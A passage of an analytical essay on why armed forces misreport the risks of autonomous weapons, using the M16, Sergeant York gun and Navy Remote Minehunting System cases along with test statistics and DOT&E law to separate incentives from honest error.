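# Why Militaries Overstate or Understate the Risks of Autonomous Systems

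## Who reports on military autonomy, and to whom

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out some actions without a human directing each one. Armed forces have used such machines for decades, from drones that fly a stored route to ships' guns that fire at incoming missiles. They also publish claims about how well the machines work and how dangerous they are, and the bodies making them often have money, missions or reputation at stake. Some official statements have made a system look better than the evidence supported, while others have exaggerated a danger. A reporting gap is the difference between what an organisation said publicly and what the evidence available to it at the time supported.

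Showing that a military overstated or understated a risk requires comparing its public statement with the test data, accident findings or budget records available to the people who made the statement. Most cases where both have come to light are American, because United States law has forced more publication than other countries' laws. This imbalance makes it hard to tell whether American forces misreport more than others.

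### Functions, and three kinds of claim

A machine's degree of autonomy varies from one function to the next. The Global Hawk surveillance drone navigates by following a route that its crew loads beforehand. The X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone, landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The computer of the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun of the early 1980s, sorted radar echoes into kinds of aircraft to identify targets. The Phalanx gun on many warships can open fire on an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor, once its crew has switched it to automatic.

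A reader therefore learns little from the word "autonomous" alone. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile but detailed account of the programme, reports that the Sergeant York found its targets by radar and aimed by computer, but a soldier still pulled the trigger when the computer gave the cue. DIVAD, for "division air defense", was the gun's earlier name. A claim about how well such a gun aims does not cover how well it identifies its targets.

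A report on a system may describe its reliability, its effectiveness in combat or its danger to people, and a good result on one does not predict a good result on the others. Reliability is how long or how often a system works without a failure that ends its mission. Effectiveness is whether it accomplishes the mission when it does work. Danger to people covers the crew, bystanders and any friendly troops it might hit. The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly on all three, for unrelated reasons. *Sergeant York* (1986), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office), recorded that the gun broke down too often and shot down too few helicopters. It also recorded that the turret turned without any audible warning to the driver, whose head might be sticking out of the hatch.

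### Two kinds of test, and one number

A developmental test is a trial that the contractor or the military's own developers run to find and fix faults, usually by checking the machine against its contract. An operational test checks whether the machine is fit for combat. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" with "typical military users".

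Developmental and operational tests can give opposite impressions of the same weapon. In its developmental test of 1984–85, the Sergeant York met or exceeded 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army checked, or 87 per cent. In the operational test that ended a month later, Pentagon evaluators found it ineffective at its main job. The warranty required the contractor, Ford Aerospace, to repair at its own expense whatever fell short of the specifications, but it did not cover failures in the operational test. The company could therefore truthfully report that it had met most of its obligations, even though the evaluators had found the gun ineffective.

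For reliability the usual yardstick is the mean time between operational mission failures, or MTBOMF:

MTBOMF = operating hours ÷ number of mission-ending failures

A vehicle that runs for 400 hours and suffers eight such failures has an MTBOMF of 50 hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of *t* hours is e^(−t/MTBOMF), where e is about 2.718. Army analysts estimated a closely related figure for the Sergeant York at 21 hours between failures, while the specification required 37. At a constant rate, the gun as tested would have completed about 32 per cent of 24-hour missions, compared with about 52 per cent for a gun that met the specification.

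### From budget request to the field

Suppose the US Army wants an unmanned truck that carries supplies along a route by itself. The first document is a budget request. The programme office, the military team responsible for developing and buying one system, drafts the case for the truck. The Army's leadership approves it and defends it in public. The Army's budget pays for both the office and the leadership. The request goes to the Secretary of Defense's staff, the White House budget office and the committees of Congress that grant the money. Nobody has test results yet, so any reliability figure in the request is a forecast.

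The contractor then builds prototypes and writes the first test reports. The programme office pays the contractor and reads the reports, and a production order worth far more than the development work may depend on them. Connor (1984), a GAO official, described such a case in Senate testimony on the Sergeant York. Ford Aerospace had assessed its gun against 26 specifications and counted 18 as met, and the Army's project office had not yet finished checking that assessment. Government developers also assess their own work. In the U.S. Army's *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, an article about software that aims a vehicle's gun at small drones, the deputy project lead calls the test results promising. That may well be true, and early results are useful to the engineers whoever collects them, but a developer's own results are weaker evidence for anyone outside the project.

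The service's own test agency then runs the operational test. The agency is independent of the programme office but belongs to the same service. It reports to the service's leaders, and the law requires the service to send the results promptly to the Pentagon. Under the U.S. Code, the money for these tests comes from the funds for the system being tested, so every extra week of trials leaves the truck's programme with less to spend on trucks. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal law, the manufacturer's staff may not run the operational test, and tests that consist only of computer simulation do not count.

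If the truck programme is large enough, or if officials single it out, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) also reviews the test plan and writes its own assessment. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services, and the office has its own line in the president's budget. It reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and the Army may not move beyond a small first batch of trucks until they receive its report. The report is not binding. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), points out that the secretary can order full production of a weapon with serious known deficiencies and that Congress can pay for it, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

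DOT&E rates systems separately on effectiveness, survivability (whether the system withstands attack, including cyberattack) and suitability, which covers reliability, maintenance and whether troops can keep the system running. According to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024, 265 systems were on its oversight list that September, before the staff cuts of 2025. It issued 29 system evaluations that year but had enough data to judge effectiveness in only 13 of them, and it rated seven of the 13 effective. Over the previous eight years, it rated 82 out of 154 effective and 70 out of 147 suitable. About half of the weapons that reach this stage are rated effective, and about half are rated suitable, which is a reason for caution when a service describes one as proven.

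GAO may examine the truck at any point. Congress funds the review, a committee usually requests it, and the Pentagon can comment on the draft. The process is independent but slow. A Senate committee chairman asked about the Sergeant York gun in November 1984, and the report came out in May 1986, nine months after the programme had ended. Congress is the most important reader because it can withhold the money, although some members have factories in their districts. The press reads public documents and some that are not public. The reporter who wrote the first critical story on the gun, in 1982, recalled in *Washington Monthly* that the Army and Ford denied it, and that the large newspapers took it up only when official documents began to confirm it. If the truck injures someone after it is fielded, accident investigators report under separate rules.

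With so many people writing reports, their findings may never be combined. Connor told the Senate that several Army groups were testing weapons and reporting piecemeal, and that nobody was responsible for working out what the results meant together. That arrangement can produce a misleading summary even if nobody intends to mislead.

### The M16 rifle

The M16 rifle is one of two weapons usually cited to explain why Congress wanted an independent tester. It had no autonomous functions, but it shows how reports of a weapon's failures can reach Congress. By mid-1967, after the rifle had been in combat for about a year and a half, enough soldiers had written home about jamming, and enough parents had forwarded the letters, that the House Armed Services Committee opened an inquiry. The journalist James Fallows recounts this in an essay excerpted on Bunk, a history site. Time's *Defense Powder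 Pains* traced the root of the problem to a change of gunpowder. The original supplier could not mass-produce its powder to the rifle's specifications, and from 1964 most of the ammunition used another type.

An Army study the following year shows how much the answer depended on who was counting. Bruno, Krause and colleagues (1968), in *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation*, gathered the average number of rounds per malfunction from five sources:

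| Source of the data | Rounds per malfunction |
|---|---|
| Field test in Panama | 296 |
| Acceptance tests of new rifles | 1,922 |
| Troop training | 2,293 |
| Endurance test | 3,040 |
| Reports from Southeast Asia | 12,400 |

The best figure is about 42 times the worst, and it came from the war zone where soldiers had been complaining. Bruno and colleagues noted that this figure, from Southeast Asia, held only on the "questionable assumption" that troops there reported every malfunction. Some of the spread has other causes. Climate and powder both affected the rifle, and at one training base poor cleaning caused about 78 per cent of reported malfunctions. Bruno and colleagues still judged the M16 "a reliable system", which the middle three rows support better than the first.

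### The Sergeant York gun

The Army planned to buy 614 Sergeant Yorks for about $4 billion to protect its tanks from helicopters and attack aircraft. Each had a crew of three and a pair of 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis. To save time, the Army chose an accelerated plan with less testing before production than usual and light government supervision of the contractors. It also negotiated options to place the first three yearly orders at fixed prices. GAO credited this approach with keeping costs stable. But the Army had to exercise each option by a set date, whether or not tests had shown that the gun worked, so officials who waited for better data risked losing a good price.

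In the 1980 contest between two prototypes, *Washington Monthly* reported, the guns fired only at drones that flew straight and level. Ford's entry scored nine hits to its rival's 19 but won the contract. A check test that began in November 1981 showed that Ford had not corrected the faults from the contest, yet Army and Pentagon officials supported production in May 1982 on the ground that the gun met most requirements. A seven-month reliability test was to follow, but after three attempts to get the prototype ready, the Army's testers called it unsuitable for testing and gave up. Pentagon officials gave a milder explanation at the time, saying that constant trials had nearly worn out some parts and that the prototype lacked features of the production model.

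Congress heard little about this. One durability and reliability test called for the gun to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and, because subsystems kept failing, drove fewer than 300 miles. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army said only that it had carried out fewer test events than planned. This is the best documented of the gaps in the Sergeant York story because GAO had both the data sheet and the test results.

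Public descriptions were even more favourable. When a congressman tried to end the programme in June 1983, Representative Robert Badham, in whose district the gun was assembled, told the House that it "is on schedule, under cost and has no significant performance problems". His claim about cost was fair, but the production decision had come about a year and a half later than first planned, partly because of a budget cut. GAO had also urged in January that the Army demonstrate the gun's reliability before ordering more. The Pentagon replied to such warnings that the technical risks did not justify a delay. The general in charge of the programme was more candid, telling a reporter that the gun would miss any aircraft that swerved because no computer could handle such a target.

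Congress passed the law that created DOT&E in September 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). Both the letter and POGO attribute the law to the M16 and Sergeant York scandals. That link is plausible but weaker than it sounds, and the Sergeant York was perhaps more the office's first large case than the reason for creating it. The M16 inquiry was already 16 years old, and the Sergeant York's most damaging tests had not yet taken place. In 1983 the evidence against the gun consisted of an abandoned reliability test, a critical audit and some bad press.

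The law also came too late to hold up the gun's production, which the Pentagon had already approved, but senior officials delayed it by refusing to place the third order without more realistic tests. In July 1984 the Army staged a five-day trial with three guns. Critics objected to the target, a drone helicopter that carried radar reflectors. *Washington Monthly* reported that the gun could not find the drone when it carried one reflector and hit it only after testers had raised the number to four. The Army answered that Soviet helicopters were larger than the drone and that the reflectors made up the difference. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert told the magazine that the boost was many times greater than that required. Outsiders could not settle the point because the exact results were secret, and the magazine is not reliable on every detail. It wrote that the test involved no radar jamming,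 but Connor described performance under electronic countermeasures as one of the things the Army assessed. GAO reached a more cautious conclusion, that the trial was too unrealistic and too small to prove anything.

A similar dispute arose over the 1985 tests. A critic who had watched the tapes said the Army blew up target drones after the gun had fired, to make misses look like hits. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that the Army said it destroyed the drones because they had strayed out of the safety zone. Range officers do destroy stray drones, and no one could tell from the footage alone which account was right.

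The operational test of April to June 1985 produced better evidence, and the disagreement over its results can be explained without trickery. It consisted of 51 valid half-hour trials. The Army had decided in advance that, to pass, friendly forces protected by the Sergeant York should lose 27 to 36 per cent fewer troops and vehicles to air attack than forces protected by the old Vulcan gun. The Army centre that ran the first evaluation doubted that 51 such varied trials could support a conclusion. It gave more weight to some 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft, and found the gun ineffective. The Army's test agency reanalysed the trials, excluding those in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat. It found that the gun met the pass mark, but acknowledged the limits of that measure. The Army secretary's office then issued the official position that the gun was significantly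 better than the Vulcan, without mentioning those limits.

Using the same data, DOT&E's evaluators agreed that the gun improved on the Vulcan but concluded that it still did not adequately protect the troops. They also called it unsuitable because it spent so much time under repair. The Army required it to be ready 90 per cent of the time. It was ready 64 per cent of the time at best, and about 33 per cent once the test agency included waits for spare parts and paperwork.

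GAO reported that the verdict on the gun became more favourable as it moved up the ranks. The Pentagon objected that the first evaluation was a quick look before all the data were in, and that the Army had admitted the gun failed against helicopters hovering beyond its range. Both points deserve weight, but the Army and DOT&E were answering different questions. One set of trials can honestly support both "better than the old gun" and "good enough to protect the force", and the organisation that wanted to keep the programme chose the first.

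Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sgt. York gun on 27 August 1985, after the Army had taken delivery of 64. Time reported that $1.8 billion had already been spent and quoted Jack Krings, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who called the gun "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces". Five days before the cancellation, senior Army officials had privately argued to Weinberger that a sudden stop would be unwise and uneconomic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986).

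### What the law requires of DOT&E

Section 139 of Title 10 sets out DOT&E's duties. The president appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, send observers to any operational test, and see all the department records the work requires. To keep the roles separate, the law allows the director to advise on developmental testing but not to be responsible for it.

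The director must send a report by 31 January each year on the past fiscal year's operational and live-fire testing to the secretary, the senior acquisition officials, the heads of the services and Congress. The report must assess every waiver of, or departure from, the agreed test plans, a requirement that directly addresses the kind of omission in the Sergeant York data sheet. The services may comment, and the director prints their comments in an appendix but need not wait for late ones. Even so, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March, after the deadline.

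Since 1994 the law has also required that if the report is classified, Congress must receive an unclassified version at the same time. In 2022 Congress extended the rule to reports that contain controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but that officials withhold from general release. The unclassified version must now be free of any such restriction. However, section 139 names Congress as the recipient and does not require publication. In August 2026, after the reports had disappeared from DOT&E's website, Senator Warren and her colleagues argued that Congress had always meant the public to see them.

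## How to tell an incentive from an honest mistake

Published test reports let outsiders compare what an armed force said with what it knew, but a mismatch does not reveal its cause. An official understates a risk by describing a system as safer or more dependable than the evidence available at the time supported, and overstates it by describing the system as less safe or dependable than that evidence supported. Suppose a programme office forecasts 60 hours between mission failures because a similar machine achieved 60, and the new machine manages only 20. The forecast was wrong, but the office did not understate the risk, because it had evidence for 60 when it made the forecast. If the office had already seen a trial result of 20 hours and still published 60, it understated the risk, even if later repairs brought the machine up to 60.

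Evidence usually supports a range rather than a single figure. An official who quotes only the favourable end of the range creates a gap between the stated risk and the evidence, even though the figure is true. An organisation may also hold evidence that its spokesman has never seen. In that case the organisation has misreported the risk although the spokesman has not lied, so whether a gap exists is a separate question from who is to blame.

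### Four explanations for a gap

Officials may report a good result from too few trials to support it. They may have enough data but read it too favourably out of sincere optimism. They may be keeping a legitimate secret that an enemy could use, such as the speed at which a gun loses track of its target. Or they may be serving an interest of their own, such as a budget or a promotion.

Optimism and self-interest are the hardest to separate. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an expert study of why public works run over budget, treats both as deception. Optimists deceive themselves, while people who use "strategic misrepresentation" deliberately deceive others to get their project funded ahead of its rivals. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that any bias in small projects that senior managers ignore probably comes from optimism, while bias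 in large strategic projects probably comes mainly from politics, with some optimism mixed in. This is only a hypothesis, but if it holds for weapons, readers have more reason to be suspicious of a claim about a flagship programme than of one about a minor one.

An interest can also make people too optimistic. An engineer who has spent ten years on a drone may honestly believe that its last fault will soon be fixed. The tests described below can show that an interest shaped a statement, but not whether the speaker knew the statement was wrong.

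### How little a small trial proves

Thin data deserves the first look because it is common and because anyone can check for it with a calculator. Suppose an unmanned truck completes 10 independent runs without a failure. If the true chance of failure on each run is *p*, the chance of 10 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^10. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

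(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A perfect score in ten runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent. A truck that broke down on a quarter of its runs would still pass such a trial without a fault about once in 18 attempts. Lowering the upper bound below 5 per cent takes 59 clean runs, and getting it below 1 per cent takes 299. The bound is a worst case, not an estimate, and the truck may be excellent. An official can truthfully report "ten out of ten", but calling the truck proven claims more than the trial showed.

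Trials that include some failures have the same weakness. *DOT&E Reliability Course* (Avery, Bell and colleagues, 2016), training material for DOT&E's staff, compares two test results for an aircraft that had to average 100 flight hours between aborts. The aircraft had five aborts in 723 hours in one test, an average of 144.6 hours, and 49 aborts in 7,052 hours in the other, an average of 143.9. The averages are almost equal, but the 80 per cent confidence interval runs from 78 to 297 hours for the short test and from 119 to 175 for the long one. Only the long test showed with any confidence that the aircraft met its requirement.

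The course also works through the 2014 operational test of a small tactical drone system at three sites. The system as a whole was required to average 50 flight hours between aborts. It averaged 15.7 hours at Twentynine Palms, in the Californian desert, and 4.2 at Camp Lejeune, on the North Carolina coast. Aboard a ship, the aircraft, not counting the launcher and control station, flew 24.4 hours without an abort. A press officer could truthfully have announced a perfect record for the aircraft at sea. But the requirement for the aircraft was 60 hours between aborts, and those flights supported only a lower bound of 15.2 hours, at 80 per cent confidence. Across all three sites, the aircraft averaged 25.9 hours.

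Even these bounds are too optimistic for autonomous systems. The formula assumes that each run is an independent sample of service conditions. But software that handles a course once will probably handle it again in the same light and weather, so ten runs over one course may provide little more information than a single run, and the bound after a single clean run is 95 per cent. New surroundings also contain scenes that no trial sampled. Chance does not easily explain the gap between the desert and coast results in the drone test.

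Updates cause a different problem, because the ten clean runs then describe software that the truck no longer carries. Changing one part of a program can alter other parts of the machine's behaviour, whereas replacing a bearing mostly affects the bearing. Engineers can rerun old trials to look for new faults, and after a small change the old record still counts for something. How much is a matter of judgment, and the programme office has an interest in a generous answer. Avery and colleagues warn that the standard statistical check for merging two sets of trials can prove that they don't belong together but can't prove that they do. They also report that between 2000 and 2014, 22 per cent of systems proved unreliable in their initial operational tests mainly because of software faults.

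Small samples can err in either direction. In another of the course's examples, one type of armoured vehicle averaged 2,197 miles between aborts in developmental testing and 8,494 in the operational test, which is normally harsher. The second figure came from one failure and not many miles. If small samples were the only cause of error, organisations would sometimes publish figures that made their weapons look too bad.

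### Why organisations misreport

Economists describe the basic problem as one of principal and agent, in which the agent knows more about the work than the principal who hired it and wants something different. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes two such relationships, one on top of the other. The institution proposing a project acts for the taxpayers but misstates costs, timing, risks and benefits to win their money, while the planners act for the institution and misstate the same things to please it. The remedies differ, in that the institution should share the financial risk and the planners should be rewarded for realistic estimates. A weapon programme has more layers than that between the contractor and Congress. Small favourable adjustments at each layer could add up to a large error in what Congress is told, even if no single misstatement is large.

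The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy, meaning undisputed control of their own work, than about a larger budget. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that each organisation has an "essence", the dominant group's view of what its mission should be, and that its members favour policies and select facts to protect it. These theories predict that militaries will exaggerate some risks as well as conceal others. An air force led by pilots has a reason to play down the faults of a new fighter and to dwell on those of a drone that might replace it.

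After an accident, avoiding blame becomes another motive for misreporting risk. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used American archives to reconstruct near-catastrophes involving nuclear weapons and bombers. He argued that the armed forces learned less from them than they should have, partly because an honest report would often harm the people who knew most about the accident. Blaming an operator was safer than blaming a procedure that a senior commander had approved, and secrecy kept commands from learning of each other's mistakes. His evidence does not settle how dangerous the arsenal was, because no accident set off a nuclear explosion and a defender of the system can read the near misses as proof that the safeguards worked. When a human operator stops a drone at the last moment, whoever writes the report can likewise present the incident as a sign of danger or as proof that the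 safeguards worked.

### False reports that protected no weapon

The best evidence on how false reports arise inside an army comes from a study unrelated to procurement, *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), published by the US Army War College. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers, held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians. They met captains at Fort Benning and Fort Lee, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders at Carlisle Barracks.

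A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had to carry out 297 days of training a year but had only 256 days available. A decade later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory training and paperwork in the deployment cycle. Admitting a shortfall was seldom acceptable, so officers had to certify work that nobody had done.

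Most officers at first denied that they had ever filed a false report. After about 20 minutes they tended to explain how they did it. In one unit the cleverest member of each nine-man squad took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. One captain's unit reported for months that 90 per cent of its vehicles were ready, though the captain expected all of them to break down if anyone ordered them to move. Officers on the Army staff in the Pentagon, who received the compliance data, told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust it, and some recalled sending up the same sort of figures themselves.

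Wong and Gerras explain this through "ethical fading", a term from behavioural research for the way people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer who signs for one counselling session that never took place may feel uneasy. After hundreds of such signatures, the officer sees only an administrative chore. Ticking a box is also easier than lying to a superior face to face. Officers excused themselves by saying that the requirement was stupid or that the lie helped their soldiers. One captain altered the recorded distance between a lieutenant and a bomb blast because the true figure might have forced an evacuation during a handover between units. Ambition also contributed, since a commander who honestly reported 85 per cent stood out when every other commander reported 100.

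The study has no random sample and no count of false reports, so it cannot show how common they were. It does show that people file false reports even when they have no weapon to protect. Anyone who finds an inflated readiness figure for a drone unit should therefore consider whether it came from an overworked captain before suspecting an effort to protect the drone. A general can then repeat the figure to Congress in good faith, and the contractor's interest in the drone may have played no part in either step.

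### Three tests for self-interest

One sign of self-interest is that two bodies read the same data differently, each in the direction that suits it. The Army and DOT&E did this with the Sergeant York's 51 trials, as did the Navy and DOT&E later with an unmanned minehunting vehicle. Such disputes are fairly rare. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), DOT&E oversaw 454 programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, and service officials said 42 of them, about 9 per cent, had significant disputes with it over operational testing. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, quotes GAO as saying that many of the disputes it reviewed ended, or were likely to end, in DOT&E's favour. That counts somewhat against the services, although it may reflect DOT&E's authority over test plans as much as the merits of its case.

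Two honest organisations can disagree because they count different things. The services write their own definitions of failure, and Avery and colleagues note that these vary between services and sometimes between similar programmes in the same service. DOT&E scores failures independently. If a drone finishes its surveillance and crashes on the way home, a service might reasonably argue that the mission succeeded, while the course teaches DOT&E's staff to count the crash as a failure. The testers also have an interest in the result, since an office that exists to find faults looks unnecessary when it finds none. A disagreement is good evidence of self-interest only if it remains after someone recalculates both sides' figures using the same definitions.

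The evidence for an incentive is stronger when a body changes its claim as its interest changes. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, these auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59 per cent. The researchers then changed the market for some plants so that auditors gained from accuracy, and those auditors reported more truthfully. Because the researchers had changed the incentive, they could attribute the change in the reports to it.

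An incentive is hard to tell from an honest mistake because a military's evidence tends to change at the same time as its interests, and no armed force runs its weapon programmes as experiments that could separate the two. A service that has just fielded a system has a new reason to praise it, but also its first data from the field. Wong and Gerras report a case that partly avoids this problem. American officers in Afghanistan and Iraq rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with, and a colonel described the ratings dropping to red when a new American unit arrived and rising to green as it prepared to leave. Training could explain the rise, but it does not easily explain why a local force would get worse whenever its American partners changed. However, newcomers may simply rate more strictly than officers who have watched months of progress, and Wong and Gerras relied on officers'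 recollections, not the ratings themselves. This kind of test is strongest when the claim reverses several times while the machine or force stays the same.

Honest errors might also be expected to fall on both sides of the truth. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86 per cent of them, and the average project cost 28 per cent more than planned. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that technical errors would scatter around zero and that a profession of sincere optimists would have learned from experience. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but conceded that they had not finally proved it. They also cited an earlier study in which planners admitted to "cooking" forecasts to satisfy their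 superiors. The data they reviewed on other large projects, including weapons systems, suggested that those were at least as prone to underestimation.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that forecasting errors can all run in the same direction without any deceit. A ministry might consider ten proposed drones, each of which would actually run for 50 hours between failures. The designers' honest forecasts range from 30 to 70 hours. The ministry funds the three designs with the highest forecasts, and all three fall short of them. The seven rejected designs are never tested, so nobody learns that some of their forecasts were too low. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that it arises whenever noisy predictions influence the choice of projects, and that stricter selection makes it worse. In their simulation of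 461 road and rail schemes proposed for Sweden's national plan, picking the 100 with the best estimated ratio of benefits to costs could produce large average overruns even when the forecasts were unbiased. They also said there was substantial evidence that planners sometimes lie.

Their objection is serious for forecasts, which compete for money, but it has much less force against an official's description of past tests. The winner's curse cannot explain why such a description leaves out the bad results, and an organisation that publishes only its best trial creates a reporting gap. The Army's data sheet on the Sergeant York, with its bland mention of fewer test events than planned, is therefore better evidence of self-interest than the Army's early hopes for the gun.

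Even an honest programme office will tend to be too optimistic before the operational test, because developmental testing, as DOT&E has reported, can miss serious problems that appear only in realistic conditions. But DOT&E has also reported that operational tests keep turning up problems that earlier testers had found and nobody had fixed. An office that knew of such a problem and called the system ready cannot claim ignorance, though it may have expected the problem to be fixed in time.

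### Why those who publish more look worse

All three tests need records, and most of the cases come from organisations that publish theirs. This can badly distort a count, as a civilian example shows. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures of failures and weaknesses in AI agents and other autonomous systems. They warn that "counts track who publishes". Companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, and nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble, so the catalogue cannot yield a failure rate. In its main group of 336 records, 24 per cent involved real harm. That share rises to 31 per cent without the records from one prolific research site, and to 40 per cent without those from the ten largest sources.

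In the same data, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records about agents that needed a person's approval for important actions and in 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous ones. This difference may reflect how each kind of case reached the public more than the behaviour of the machines. Nearly all the records in the first group came from researchers and companies demonstrating or disclosing a weakness, while more than half of those in the second came from attacks and accidents in actual use. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but their warning about this difference makes the data look less alarming.

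Armed forces present the same problem with fewer records. American law makes many failures public, while a country that publishes neither its failures nor its operating hours may appear to have a spotless record. *Lying to Ourselves* shows how publication hurts a military's reputation, since an Army institution published it and the US Army looks less honest as a result than armies that never asked the question. The disclosure model discussed under secrecy covers what readers should infer from silence.

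Selection bias also occurs within a country. Auditors looked closely at the Sergeant York because it was already in trouble, and programmes that report accurately rarely attract an inquiry. Documented gaps can therefore show how misreporting happens, but not how often. Comparing an organisation's statements with its own records, or following one programme over time, avoids much of this problem. For comparisons between countries, counts of known accidents are of little use without the number of hours or missions over which they occurred.

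## Procurement politics and the programme that must survive

The usual explanation for favourable reports on weapons is that a programme needs good news to keep its money. Set out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A programme's funding depends on the progress it reports.
2. The programme office and its contractor control the early test data.
3. Bad news costs the people in charge their budgets and perhaps their promotions.
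4. Official reports on unfinished weapons therefore lean towards the favourable.

The conclusion can hold without anyone lying, because an office that needs a good result and decides how to count failures can choose the generous rule each time and sincerely defend each choice. The premises are not always true, since Congress sometimes pays for weapons that have done badly in tests, and a service sometimes tries to scrap its own programme. The US Navy's Remote Minehunting System is a good test of the argument because the Navy and DOT&E scored some of the same trials over several years and both sets of results became public.

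### A minehunter that kept breaking down

The system's vehicle, a diesel craft of about seven tons, towed a sonar and ran just below the surface with only its mast showing. A Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, was to launch it and stay outside the minefield. According to DOT&E, the vehicle could search on its own beyond the horizon but could identify mines on the seabed only within line-of-sight radio range of the ship. Testers kept separate figures for the vehicle and the whole system because a broken sonar stops the system even if the vehicle works.

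The Navy started the programme in 1993 and originally required 150 hours between mission failures. Bailey, Gallo and colleagues (2010) gathered the test results in *Remote Minehunting System*, a study for the Pentagon by the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses. The first test, in April 2005, gave 22 hours. Later results varied widely, from 92 hours in July 2008 to 12 hours that September. Bailey and colleagues calculated that the first test gave the Navy enough information to conclude that the design fell short. The Navy nevertheless bought three vehicles in July 2005, four in 2006 and one in 2008, for $103.7 million in total.

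As engineers find and fix a machine's faults, they expect the time between failures to grow roughly as a power of the accumulated test time, typically with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.6. Bailey and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.23 for the minehunter, which means that ten times as much testing multiplies the time between failures by about 1.7, compared with about 4 at the top of the usual range.

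In December 2009 the Navy told Congress that the average cost of a vehicle, including development, had risen by 85 per cent, from $12.1 million to $22.4 million in 2006 dollars. This was a critical breach of the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to end a programme whose costs rise this much unless it certifies that the programme should continue. Bailey and colleagues attributed about half of the increase to a decision to buy 52 production vehicles instead of 106, which they thought had nothing to do with the vehicle's breakdowns. Reliability problems accounted for about a quarter, and much of the rest arose because the original estimate had left out some costs.

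The Pentagon let the programme continue in June 2010 on condition that the vehicle became more reliable. The new target was 75 hours, half the original requirement. The Navy argued that the old figure was out of date because it did not account for the vehicle's role on the new ship. That may be a good reason, but the lower target also made the test easier to pass. Lockheed Martin, which built the vehicle, received a contract worth up to $52.7 million to improve its reliability and run a test programme (AFCEA, *Lockheed Martin to Improve Remote Vehicle Reliability*), so the company tested its own repairs.

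### The announcements of 2013

Lockheed Martin (2011) announced a "critical testing milestone" when the vehicle completed 500 hours of reliability testing. Completing those hours did not by itself show that the vehicle had become more reliable.

In June 2013 the Navy finished a four-month trial of the Remote Minehunting System off Palm Beach, Florida, completing 47 missions over more than 850 hours. Naval Technology's *Remote Minehunting System (RMS) for the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reported that the programme manager, Steve Lose, said initial analysis showed the trial had "met or exceeded" its objectives. In Reuters' *Testing shows big improvement in Lockheed unmanned minehunter* (2013), Lose said the system averaged 115 hours between breakdowns, up from 45, and that Lockheed stood to receive orders for 44 more vehicles if the next phase went well. After a second trial that autumn, he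 said the result "validates the success" of the reliability programme, according to Army Recognition's *Navy's LCS Remote Minehunting System Completes Developmental Testing*.

The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2014), a status report for which the Navy was responsible, gave Congress higher figures for the vehicle's mean time between operational mission failures (MTBOMF): 213.7 hours in the first trial, over 855 hours of operation, and 192.5 hours in the second, over 385 hours with two failures. The programme office had decided that a planned third round of improvements was unnecessary and had spent the savings on fitting the minehunter to its ship. The programme still planned to have 54 vehicles, including two development models, at a total cost of about $1.5 billion.

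The Navy had given two figures for the first trial, 115 hours to the press and 213.7 to Congress. The second figure implies four failures in 855 hours. DOT&E, however, recorded only 438 hours of testing in the water for this phase, although it dated the testing slightly earlier than the Navy did. Four failures in 438 hours would average one about every 110 hours, close to the figure Lose gave Reuters. The higher figure given to Congress may have come from counting hours the vehicle spent ashore.

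### How the Navy counted hours and failures

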